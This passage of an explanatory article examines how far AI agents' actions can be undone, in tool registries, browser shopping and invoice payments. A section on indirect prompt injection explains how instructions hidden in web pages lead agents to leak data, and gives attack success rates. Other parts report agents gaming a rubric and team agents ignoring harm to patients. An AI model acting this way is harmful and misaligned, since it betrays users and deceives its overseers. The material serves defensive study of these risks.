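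An agent can also game a rubric. If it knows that its marketing plan will earn points for mentioning customer research, it can mention some without using it. Hiding the rubric helps for the same reason that hiding tests does. The company can also compare the scores with sales to learn whether high-scoring plans sell more, but only after it has spent the money.

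## How much agent work can be undone today?

A company can't recover money spent on a bad marketing campaign by scoring the plan correctly afterwards. Most agents work inside private systems, so it is hard to measure how often they take irreversible steps like this. But model providers can see the tool calls that pass through their own services, and Anthropic analysed nearly a million of them in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy.

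### One call in 125

The researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build products on its models. Privacy rules prevented them from inspecting the calls by hand, so Claude judged each one, using the operator's instructions and the conversation up to that point. It reached these estimates:

- 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval.
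- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The last figure is one call in 125, or about 8,000 calls in the sample. It is low partly because nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where most steps only read, edit or test files.

The figures on human involvement are probably too high, and Anthropic treats them as upper bounds. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found that nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

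A person can also be involved without checking much. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they think harder about a whole plan than about a single command.

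The 0.8% figure is uncertain. It would be 1.6% if Claude missed half of the irreversible calls, and 0.4% if half of the calls it flagged were reversible. Anthropic can't tell whether a financial trade took place or was part of a test. It also can't see what its customers' systems do next, so an email that appears to have been sent may be waiting for a person to approve it. Claude could also have missed irreversible calls, because a command can look harmless and still do lasting damage, as Prisma's "migrate diff" did to the Supabase developer.

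The sample also counts calls rather than tasks, so agents that make many small calls dominate it. Suppose 80 coding tasks take 100 calls each and can all be undone, while 20 customer-service tasks take five calls each and end with an email, which can't be undone. Only 20 of the 8,100 calls, or about 0.25%, are irreversible, but 20% of the tasks include one.

All the data come from one provider between late 2025 and early 2026, and people have since given agents larger jobs. A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Over seven months, the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, while use for deploying and running code, analysing data and writing documents grew. Deploying code brings an agent closer to the commit point than debugging does.

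*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The share of individual users who had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. These figures don't measure how much of the delegated work people could undo, but longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to do something permanent.

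### From one call to a hundred

If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, the chance that any one call is reversible is 0.992. If the calls are also independent, meaning that one call has no bearing on the next, the chance that all 100 calls in a run are reversible is 0.992 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45

The run would therefore include at least one irreversible call about 55% of the time. The same calculation gives 8% for a run of 10 calls and 98% for a run of 500.

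Real calls aren't independent. An agent that fixes bugs in a sandbox may be unable to send email, while one that answers customers sends it regularly. An agent may also make dozens of reversible calls to prepare a single message. In all three rows below, an average of 0.8% of calls are irreversible, but the result for a run of 100 calls depends heavily on how those irreversible calls are distributed.

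| How the irreversible calls are distributed | Share of 100-call runs with at least one |
|---|---|
| No run has more than one | 80% |
| They fall at random | 55% |
| One run in 20 has 16 of them, and the others have none | 5% |

The 55% figure is therefore neither a forecast nor a worst case. Anthropic has no reliable way to group API calls into sessions, so its data can't be used to tell which row is closest to reality. The first and third rows both describe plausible agents, and a mixture of the two uses the API.

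If a company's agents make 10,000 calls a day and do the same mix of work as those in the sample, it should expect an average of about 80 irreversible calls a day, however those calls are distributed. Most of them may be what the company wanted, since even a correct email can't be unsent. The count also gives every call the same weight, so publishing a whole customer database counts the same as confirming one delivery date.

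A low rate of irreversible calls helps oversight only if the software can identify those calls before they run. A person who had to approve one call in 125 could give each more thought than someone prompted at almost every step.

### What a catalogue of tools shows

Waghmare and Sufi tried to record that information for 536 tools on 20 servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Each tool in the registry has a draft rating in one of the researchers' five classes, from no effect to irreversible. The table shows the draft ratings and the results of Sufi's review of a sample.

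| Draft class | Tools in the registry | Tools rated in the review | Review agreed | Review chose "irreversible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 (62.1%) | 34 | 28 | 3 |
| Restorable | 31 (5.8%) | 31 | 1 | 5 |
| Compensable | 18 (3.4%) | 16 | 5 | 7 |
| Hard to recover | 39 (7.3%) | 33 | 11 | 20 |
| Irreversible | 115 (21.5%) | 34 | 30 | 30 |

The registry's share of irreversible tools is about 27 times Anthropic's share of irreversible calls. Both figures can be right, because the registry lists each tool once, however often agents use it. For example, an agent might have five tools, for searching files, reading them, editing them, running tests and sending email. Only the email tool is irreversible, so 20% of the agent's tools are irreversible. If the agent sends one email in every 125 calls, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible.

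The registry also rates most tools by the broadest effect they can have, while Claude judged what each call appeared to do. The registry rates a tool that can run any database command as irreversible, even if an agent mostly uses it to correct one row at a time and somebody has saved the old values. Nobody chose the 20 servers to represent what agents use in practice.

Catalogues can also understate how much agents change things. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available tools and estimated their popularity from download counts, which were available for about a fifth of the servers. Tools that change something outside the agent made up 36.0% of the catalogue but 64.8% of downloads, up from 27% of downloads sixteen months earlier, in November 2024. Most of these tools do medium-stakes work such as editing files, so irreversible actions may not have grown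 as fast.

A catalogue of tools can differ from actual use, largely because a few tools are much more popular than the rest. Servers published by established companies, such as PayPal and Google, accounted for under 5% of the tools that Stein found but about 58% of the downloads. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because an agent may call a downloaded tool thousands of times or never.

#### How reliable are the ratings?

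Sufi's review changed about half of the draft ratings, mostly in the middle of the scale. The review kept the draft rating for 28 of the 34 tools rated as having no effect and 30 of the 34 rated as irreversible. Of the 31 tools rated as restorable, it kept one in that class and moved the rest to stricter ones. A tool's name doesn't show whether its changes meet the conditions for exact restoration.

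The review included every tool from the two smallest classes, where disagreement was greatest. Weighting each class by its size in the registry raises agreement between the draft and the review from 51% to about 74%. It also raises the share of irreversible tools from 21.5% to about 31%, because the review was usually stricter than the draft. Both estimates are rough, since changing a few ratings among the tools with no effect would shift them noticeably.

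The match rate is also weak evidence of which ratings are correct. Sufi helped write the paper, and some of the AI's proposed ratings contained errors. For example, the AI rated a browser search tool as having no effect, although the tool can save its output to a file. The review left two payment tools unrated because there was too little evidence of how they worked. Waghmare and Sufi say that a proper test would need several people to rate the tools independently, using the same rules about which effects to count.

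### What the labels leave out

A program that runs an agent usually has no such registry. It has the Model Context Protocol's four labels, if the tool's maker has filled them in. Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes to see how much information the labels carry. They used three of the four, because whether a call is safe to repeat doesn't affect its class.

| What the labels indicate | Class in the translation |
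|---|---|
| The tool only reads | No effect |
| It makes changes and reaches outside systems | Irreversible |
| It makes changes in a closed system without destroying anything | Restorable |
| It can destroy something in a closed system | Hard to recover |

Of the 536 tools, 481 had usable labels. The class translated from these labels matched the registry's draft for 363 tools and differed for 118. It was stricter than the draft for 85 of those 118 and more lenient for 33.

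No combination of labels leads to "compensable". Suppose the online shop's agent has one tool that charges a customer's card and another that publishes text on the shop's website. Both make changes and reach outsiders, so both can carry the same labels. But the shop can refund a mistaken charge, and it can't make people forget a customer's address once it has been published. Four yes-or-no labels can't record which action offsets the charge, what that action costs or how long the shop has to use it.

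As a result, the labels were wrong for all 13 compensable tools that the researchers could compare. Eleven were labeled irreversible, which would lead to stricter treatment than they need. The other two were labeled restorable, so an agent could use them without asking, as if their actions could be undone without consequence.

The differences between the labels and the registry matter most when they change whether the agent has to ask for approval. If approval is required for any tool rated compensable or worse, the labels and the registry lead to different results for 61 tools. Under the labels, the agent would have to ask before using 41 tools that need no approval under the registry. It could use the other 20 without asking, even though they need approval under the registry. The registry lists 14 of those 20 as irreversible, and ten of the 14 have a read-only label. Some of these differences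 may be mistakes in the registry, whose ratings are still drafts.

Many servers supply no labels, so the translation follows the protocol's cautious defaults and treats their tools as irreversible. A program that followed those defaults strictly would bring back the constant prompts that users approve without much thought. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, programs vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

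Developers have proposed several additions to the labels. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) describes one that would mark whether a tool's effects can be undone. This would help distinguish the refundable charge from the published address, but it would omit the cost of undoing an action and the deadline for doing so. It would also give one answer for the whole tool, even though some of a database tool's changes are easy to reverse and others aren't. A group working on the labels is considering whether a program should instead evaluate some of them when the tool is called.

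The maker of a tool can also add custom fields, including one that names the undo action. Ordinary programs ignore fields they don't recognise, so this works mainly where one organisation controls both the tools and the program that runs the agent. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which summarises the protocol's July 2026 revision, lists no change to the four labels.

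## What is lost when an agent works through a web browser?

Labels on tools are little help when an agent works in a web browser. The agent's main tool is the click, and the same kind of click can open a product page or pay for the product. The website determines what the click does, and it usually belongs to somebody else.

### How a browser agent works

A browser agent works in a loop. Software gives the model a description of the current page, the model chooses an action, and the browser carries it out and shows the result. The description may be a screenshot with a numbered box around everything the agent can click, or it may be the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's headings, buttons and fields that browsers create for blind people's screen readers. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024), an early experiment with web agents, used both. According to Anthropic, such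 an agent can take actions such as opening web addresses, filling in forms, clicking buttons and downloading files.

Some agents run as an extension in the user's own browser. Others use a browser on a remote computer, like the one described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). A remote browser keeps the agent away from files on the user's computer, but the agent usually still needs the user's accounts to buy or book anything. Once a user has logged in, a website recognises them by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every request. The agent's requests carry the same cookie, so the agent can do almost anything the user can on that site.

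A web agent also sees less than a coding agent, which can open any file in the project. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a web agent can read the page but has no direct access to the data on the website's server. It learns what data a shop has stored only if a page displays it.

### One purchase, from search to payment

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a desk lamp from a shop where the user has an account. Details vary between shops, but a typical purchase goes like this:

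| Step | What changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Search for lamps | The page on the screen | Go back |
| Open a product page | The page on the screen | Go back |
| Put a lamp in the basket | The basket that the shop stores for the account | Remove the lamp |
| Type a new delivery address | Text in the browser | Delete the text |
| Save the address | The shop's record of the customer | Enter the old address again, if anyone still has it |
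| Press "Place order" | The shop's list of orders, the card payment and soon the warehouse's work | Ask the shop to cancel, or return the lamp |

The commit point is the last click. Until then, the user can abandon the purchase and lose nothing except perhaps the old address. Afterwards, getting the money back depends on the shop and the card company. Some shops save the customer's card and address and put a "Buy now" button on the product page, so the commit point can come three steps earlier than the agent's user expects.

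Dihan and colleagues built software that tries to recognise clicks with lasting effects. It separates temporary state, such as the scroll position or text in an unsent form, from persistent state, such as the shop's records and the browser's cookies. Before a click, it treats the Enter key and most buttons as risky, except those with labels such as "search" or "back". After the click, it examines the request the browser sent. A GET request normally fetches data, while a POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE request usually changes something on the server.

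The second check found only about 37% of the actions flagged by the first to be destructive. It is more reliable than the first, but it runs only after the shop has received the order. It is also coarse, because in many shops adding a lamp to the basket and paying for it both send POST requests, so the request type doesn't show which one places the order.

### What becomes of the six properties

An agent's changes are harder to see on a website because the user can't get a diff of the site's database. The user gets a list of clicks, perhaps with a screenshot of each page, and has to work out what the site now stores. If the agent changed the delivery address, the evidence may be one screenshot out of sixty, and if the site changed something without displaying it, the user has no evidence of the change.

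Screenshots do have one advantage over diffs, since anyone who shops online can understand a picture of a checkout page. The user can also watch the agent as it works. But Fortune (2025) reports that when OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, the programmer Simon Willison complained that the main defence against attacks seemed to be users constantly watching the agent. A user who has to watch every click saves little time by delegating the shopping.

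In a browser, whether the agent's actions can be undone depends on the website. With Git, the developer's own machine holds the old versions and the commands to restore them. An online shop holds the order on its server and decides whether to offer a cancel button, how long the button works and what it restores. The browser's back button returns to an earlier page but doesn't cancel the order.

When an agent buys a lamp online for a user, a sandbox can contain its effects on the user's computer but not the purchase itself, because the agent has to order from the real shop for the lamp to arrive. Coding agents avoid this problem by working on a copy of the code, but a customer has no copy of the shop for the agent to use.

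When an agent buys a lamp online, software can check some of the result, such as whether the price, quantity and address match the user's request. The order confirmation shows that the purchase went through, but not whether the lamp was a sensible choice. These checks also rely on information from the website, so an error on the page can mislead both the agent and the software checking its work.

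The shop normally attributes the order to the customer in its records, because the agent used the customer's login. Bashi AI had the same problem with agents that worked through Manji's account. The company that runs the agent may keep a log of its clicks, but the shop can't see that log and has no particular reason to trust it.

Interruptibility is reduced less than the other properties, since the user can stop the agent between any two clicks. But a website applies each step as it arrives, so stopping the agent can leave a task half done. For example, the user might stop an agent that is changing a hotel booking after it cancels the old room but before it reserves the new one. Half-finished code can stay on a branch for weeks without affecting anyone.

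### When closing a tab loses a draft

Text that has never left the browser ought to be the easiest thing to recover. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by typing drafts into a web form, closing the tab and trying to get them back. The form came with five kinds of editor:

- a plain text box that saved nothing;
- a text box that used session storage, which the browser keeps for a single tab;
- a text box that saved every change in local storage, which the browser keeps for the website even after the tab closes;
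- a text box that saved only the first edit in local storage;
- a rich editor, the kind that allows formatting, with no saving.

They tried two ways of recovering the text in Chromium (the open-source browser on which Chrome is based), Firefox and Safari.

| Editor | Opening the address again, all three browsers | Reopening the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopening the closed tab, Safari |
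|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box | Nothing | Full draft | Nothing |
| Session storage | Nothing | Full draft | Nothing |
| Every change saved | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| First edit saved | First edit only | Full draft | First edit only |
| Rich editor | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The researchers also restarted Chromium and Firefox with the text boxes open. Only text in local storage came back when they used the same user profile, and nothing came back when they used a separate one. Giving an agent a fresh profile for each session is a sensible way to limit its access, but it also discards any draft that exists only in the browser.

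Each result in the table comes from two drafts, with one repetition. Scripts controlled Chromium and Firefox, while the researchers used Safari's ordinary menus, so the browsers may not explain the whole difference. The tests also left out drafts saved on a server, which many email services provide. Even so, the registry's single rating of "close tab" as hard to recover can't be right, because whether the same text survived depended on the editor, the browser and the recovery method.

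### Going back on test sites and live sites

An agent that makes a mistake on a website would do better if it could go back to an earlier point and try something else. Much of the early research on this used test websites. WebArena, a common benchmark, has working imitations of an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Researchers run the servers themselves, so they can restore every site after each run, and a program can check the result of each of the 812 tasks against a known answer.

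*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* tested an agent that considered up to five actions at each page, followed the promising ones up to five steps deep, and used a model to score the pages it reached. To return from a dead end, the software reset the test site and repeated the actions that led to the earlier page, because the back button could lose the scroll position and text the agent had typed. Search raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 15.0% to 19.2%, and on a version with more visual tasks from 18.9% to 26.4%.

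On a live shop, an agent using the same method could place an order, judge it a mistake and have no way to reset the shop. The paper acknowledges that some actions, such as placing an order, can't be undone, and says that real use would require keeping them out of the search. It adds that search may be easier in programming or Excel, where an agent can always undo its actions or start again.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) later tried to manage without a reset on live websites, in *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*. Their software recorded the address of each page. When the model judged that it had gone wrong, it chose an earlier page and the browser loaded that address. With Llama 3.3, the success rate rose from 38.1% to 44.3% on one benchmark and from 20.9% to 24.1% on another. The gains with a second model were smaller, and on one benchmark the gain was less than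 the variation between runs.

This kind of rollback returns the browser to an earlier page but doesn't undo changes made on the website. If the agent has put the wrong lamp in the basket, loading the earlier page doesn't take it out. Zhang and colleagues warn that real changes may be much harder to revert, or impossible.

When WebOperator, Dihan and colleagues' system, detects a lasting change, it rules out returning to any earlier page and starts a new search from the current one. It prioritizes harmless actions early on and postpones destructive ones. Before going back to a page, it tries the route in a second tab, compares each page along the way with a saved copy, and abandons the attempt if they differ.

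The rehearsal is not entirely safe, because both tabs normally use the same account on the same server. If the software has misclassified a lasting change as harmless, rehearsing the step could make the change again. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for engineering tasks that avoids this danger. When the agent rewinds, the system restores its files and reads the earlier results from a log instead of running the steps again. It cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services, so it would not cancel an order either.

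WebOperator completed 54.6% of the WebArena tasks with GPT-4o, and it went back at least once in about 40% of its successes. In a smaller trial of 155 tasks, adding simple tree search to the agent lowered its success rate from 54.8% to 51.6%. Handling destructive actions and adding safe return points left the rate unchanged. A better rule for choosing the next action raised it to 58.7%, and adding the rehearsals raised it to 60.0%. The last improvement was two tasks, so the trial provides little evidence of how much the rehearsals help.

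These experiments used old models, and current agents would probably score much higher. But test sites differ from live ones whatever the model, and this affects how to interpret any score. If an agent orders the wrong lamp on a test site, researchers can erase the order before the next run. An agent that searches by resetting the site also has an advantage it would lose on a live site, which customers can't reset. A check that looks only for the intended result may miss other changes the agent made.

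Tests on live sites are more realistic but give weaker measurements. Websites change, and outside researchers can't inspect their databases, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the runs. Researchers also can't let agents make hundreds of test purchases without sending real orders to shops. A high score on either kind of site is therefore evidence that an agent can navigate websites, but much weaker evidence that it can be trusted with the final click that, for example, places an order.

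### What the same-origin rule stops

Browsers do have a strong form of containment, the same-origin rule, which generally stops code from one website from reading data from another. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address. If a user has a bank account open in one tab and a discount site in another, code on the discount site can't read the bank balance, even though the browser is logged in to the bank. Browsers keep sites' data separate by default, but sites can agree to share it.

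Browser makers designed the same-origin rule to restrict code inside web pages. It does not limit people, who can read a booking reference in an email and type it into an airline's website. An agent acting for the user can do the same, which is one of its most useful abilities. But the agent can also read a private email and type the contents into a stranger's form. The rule blocks neither action, because both consist of ordinary reading and typing.

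A user can reduce the risk by logging the agent in only to the sites it needs for a task. An agent buying a lamp doesn't need access to the user's bank account or medical records. But many errands involve two private sites at once, such as email and an airline, so the agent needs access that could cause a leak.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or document that an agent will read while working for somebody else. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text together and may treat both as instructions. If the agent has access to private accounts, the attacker doesn't need to break the browser's same-origin rule, because the agent can carry data from one site to another.

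OpenAI describes a new kind of threat in which the attacker targets the agent instead of deceiving a person or exploiting a flaw in the browser. The company said in December 2025 that some attacks on AI browsers are likely here to stay (Nolan, 2025).

Independent tests of prompt injection give very different success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if it caused a harmful action and concealed it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. The attackers could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't. In *INFUSE* (2026), the average success rate was 19.6% according to an AI judge and 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%)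 than against the smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%), so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. A weak model may also fail to carry out the attacker's instructions properly.

Of the figures developers publish about their own models, Anthropic's are the most detailed here. In the table, the Opus 4.5 results come from an Anthropic post on its browser extension, the Opus 4.6 results from VentureBeat's account of the February 2026 system card, and the Fable 5.1 results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September. An adaptive attacker adjusts its methods to what works, unlike one using a fixed attack.

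| Model | Where the agent worked | Attack | Extra safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | Off | 8.0% of attacks |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | Adaptive, 100 attempts per environment | On | 1.4% of attacks |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | One attempt | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts | Off | 78.6% chance of at least one success |
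| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts | On | 57.1% chance of at least one success |
| Fable 5.1 | Graphical interface | Fixed, up to 15 attempts | Off | 4.1% chance of at least one success |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | Off | 9.3% of attempts, with a success in 31 of 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding | Adaptive, 200 attempts per scenario | On | 2.1% of attempts, with a success in 18 of 40 scenarios |

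The rows come from different tests, so they don't form a trend, but they show how much the results depend on the test conditions. In coding, fixed attacks had only a 0.3% chance of beating Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts, while the adaptive attacker succeeded in 9.3% of its attempts. The adaptive attacker had trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, an advantage that Anthropic says real attackers typically lack. A determined attacker is probably more dangerous than the fixed attacks suggest, and the adaptive results probably overstate the danger from an ordinary one.

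The same model can get a different score when the test changes. In July, attackers had a 2.0% chance of beating Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts on the benchmark of fixed attacks run by the security company Gray Swan, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's September figure for the same model was 4.8%, but those results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. On the September version, attackers had a 9.2% chance against the best model from another developer and between a 24% and 53% chance against most of them.

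The Decoder reports that no browser attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 test scenarios, and Anthropic lists browser use among the areas where the model's resistance improved most. This is an excellent result, but 129 scenarios can't rule out a low success rate. If 2.3% of attacks worked, 129 independent attempts would still all fail about 5% of the time. According to Anthropic's September system card, browser attacks first developed against the older Opus 4.7 still succeed against more recent models when the additional safeguards are off.

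Those safeguards work at two points. One program checks what the agent reads and flags text that looks like an injected instruction, and another can block a dangerous action before it happens. An attack has to get past both. Injected instructions are harder to spot because ordinary web pages are full of instructions, such as "click here" or "enter your card number".

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measures this difficulty with 38,675 pairs of web pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. It tested 16 models as detectors, and even leading ones often flagged harmless pages. A specialised detector was faster, cheaper and more accurate overall, but the paper warns that attacks on real websites may differ from those in its collection. If a detector interrupts too many harmless tasks, users have a reason to switch it off, as some did with sandboxes.

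A low attack success rate also offers less protection when attackers can easily make many attempts. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of them. Fable 5.1 fell for 0.1% of single attempts in Gray Swan's test. At that rate, an attack that reached a thousand agents would succeed against one of them on average.

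## What is lost, and what is gained, inside a company's business systems?

Many of the emails that agents read at work are requests for money. Suppose the online shop buys cardboard boxes, and the supplier emails an invoice for £480. An agent handles it and makes one mistake, recording the amount as £840.

### One invoice in four systems

The agent reads the invoice in the shop's email and enters a bill in the accounting system. A manager approves the bill in a separate approval system without comparing it with the invoice. The agent then sends a payment order to the bank and emails the supplier that the money is coming.

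| System | What happens | How to undo it | What the undo doesn't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | The agent records a bill for £840 | Delete the draft or, once the bill is final, add a correcting entry | A payment already made |
| Approval | The manager approves the bill | Withdraw the approval before the payment leaves | The wrong bill |
| Bank | The bank sends £840 | Cancel in time, or ask the supplier to return £360 | The supplier's decision whether to cooperate |
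| Email | The agent tells the supplier about the payment | Send a correction | The first message |

No single command undoes the whole chain. If somebody corrects the bill after the payment, the books show the right cost, but the bank account is still £360 short. Restoring the accounting system from the previous day's backup would remove the bill but not the payment. Similarly, after PocketOS restored an old backup, Stripe was still billing customers who were no longer in the database.

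The four systems also have no common history like the one Git keeps for a project's files. To find out what the agent did, someone must match the time of an email with a bill number, a name in the approval record and a bank reference. A log of the agent's tool calls would make this easier, if the shop keeps one.

The agent also cannot rehearse on a full copy. Some accounting systems offer a practice company with invented data, and some banks offer a test connection. These help show whether the software works, but no money moves in a practice bank, and no real supplier is there to question a strange payment. The bill for £840 would probably go through the practice system without trouble.

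Once the payment leaves, the shop may get little help from its bank. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, governs payment orders from businesses. A company and its bank can agree on a security procedure, such as a code that accompanies each order. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin, explains that if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the company even if nobody authorised it. A company that gives an agent the code therefore takes on most of the risk of the payments the agent orders.

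### Controls from bookkeeping

Before computers, companies couldn't roll back payments either. Bookkeepers developed other ways to catch mistakes and theft, and modern accounting systems still use them.

Separation of duties means that no one person controls a payment from start to finish. If one clerk enters a bill and another has to approve it, a dishonest clerk can't invent a supplier and pay it without help. The approver may also notice an honest mistake. Approval limits cap the size of the bills each person can approve. A clerk at the shop might approve bills up to £500, a manager up to £5,000, and the owner anything larger.

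A correcting entry fixes a mistake without erasing it. The accountant cancels the wrong bill with an equal and opposite entry, then records the right one:

| Entry | Cost of boxes | Owed to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Original bill | £840 | £840 |
| Cancellation | −£840 | −£840 |
| Correct bill | £480 | £480 |
| Total | £480 | £480 |

This works like a revert in Git, but many accounting systems go further and don't allow anyone to delete a finalized entry. In those systems, an agent could not hide a bad bill the way it could hide a bad code change by deleting a project's Git folder.

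An audit trail records who created, changed and approved each entry, and when. Ordinary users usually can't edit it.

Reconciliation compares the company's books with records someone else keeps, most often the bank's. It finds payments missing from the books and bills the company has paid twice. It would not find the shop's mistake straight away, because the books and the bank both show £840. The supplier's next statement would reveal it by showing a £360 overpayment. The shop could have caught the mistake earlier by comparing the bill with its original order for £480. That check takes little effort and uses a standard the agent didn't set, as long as the agent didn't also write the order.

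### Which controls assume a person?

Reconciliation and correcting entries depend on arithmetic and outside records, so they work much the same whether a person or an AI agent made the mistake. The other controls depend more on how people behave.

| Control | What it assumes | How an agent can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties | Two people would both have to be careless or dishonest | One agent uses both people's accounts |
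| Approval limits | A person can approve only so many payments in a day | An agent approves hundreds of payments, each just under the limit |
| Audit trail | Each account belongs to one person | An agent works through an employee's account |
| Correcting entries | Nobody can delete the original | Little changes |
| Reconciliation | Somebody else keeps the second record | The same agent explains away the differences |

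If the agent uses the clerk's account, the audit trail lists the clerk as the author of the £840 bill. The record doesn't show whether the clerk typed the figure, told the agent to enter it or didn't know about it. Bashi AI had the same problem with code approvals. Giving agents their own identities would fix the record, but it wouldn't correct the payment.

An agent that can both enter and approve a bill causes a bigger problem. If it uses a different account for each task, the accounting system treats the rule separating these tasks as satisfied. But when the agent approves the bill, it may rely on the figure it entered earlier. If it opens the invoice again, it may misread the same blurred digit. An attacker's instruction hidden in the invoice would also have two chances to influence the same model.

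A daily total for each agent would repair the approval limits fairly well, because software can add up payments as quickly as the agent makes them. Separation of duties is harder to repair, because it depends on the second judgement being independent of the first.

### Is a second agent an independent check?

A company could give the approval to a different agent. The closest evidence comes from software work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which a project manager and eight programmers all ran on the same Claude model.

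In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Their safety score was the share of sepsis patients the program caught.

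In a second task with the same kind of conflict, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to attract many views while avoiding misinformation, although the most popular articles were mostly false. The safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation. The table shows how far the teams' average scores fell below those of single agents.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
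|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 15 points |

The most capable model had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team that did well on one job will do well on the next.

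The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had an AI model read the agents' transcripts and record whether anyone had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often. Some agents saw the harm and said nothing, and others said it was another agent's job.

These three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task but only 16% on the recommender, and the 16% could be due to chance. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the sepsis gap but a weak one for the recommender gap. The researchers observed these behaviours and didn't assign them at random, so even the 84% doesn't prove that less checking caused the lower scores.

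The results on review are the most relevant to invoices. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a dedicated reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the project manager. No work counted as finished until its reviewer approved it. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system.

Combining two other changes worked better. The project manager wrote a document of safety requirements, and one agent became responsible for the finished program's safety and could change any part of it. With both changes, teams scored close to or above single agents in nearly every case. The main exception was the recommender with Opus 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained.

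The researchers also tested office work by having teams of 11 or 12 agents write consulting proposals. The ten requests ranged from managing waste at a car plant to helping a client get round sanctions. Another Claude model graded the ethics of each proposal. With Opus 4.1, teams scored clearly lower than a single agent, while the gap was smaller for most of the newer models. The Opus 4.1 teams scored higher than the single agent once they were given an ethics lead from outside their chain of command, a role more like an internal auditor's than a second clerk's.

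None of these agents paid bills, and the software tasks forced a conflict that most invoices don't contain. The study also covers only Claude models and doesn't test a reviewer running on a different model from the agent it reviews. It is still good evidence against assuming that a second agent's approval is as independent as a second person's. Companies do have a reason to use teams of agents despite the risk. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 12 tasks, found that teams could do better work while behaving less ethically.

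The successful remedy would be hard to use in a finance department because it relies on an agent that can change anything, which separation of duties is meant to prevent. A company could instead let one agent inspect the order, the invoice and the payment, and allow it to stop a payment but not to make one. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test that arrangement, but it would keep one agent responsible for the whole task without giving it control of the money.

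### An inbox and an order to stop

An accounting system can block an unapproved payment even if the agent has forgotten that it needs approval. An ordinary mailbox has no approval step, so a user who wants one has to ask the agent for it.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, used OpenClaw, a program that runs an agent on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue recalls asking the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to PC Gamer (2026), this had worked for weeks on a small practice inbox.

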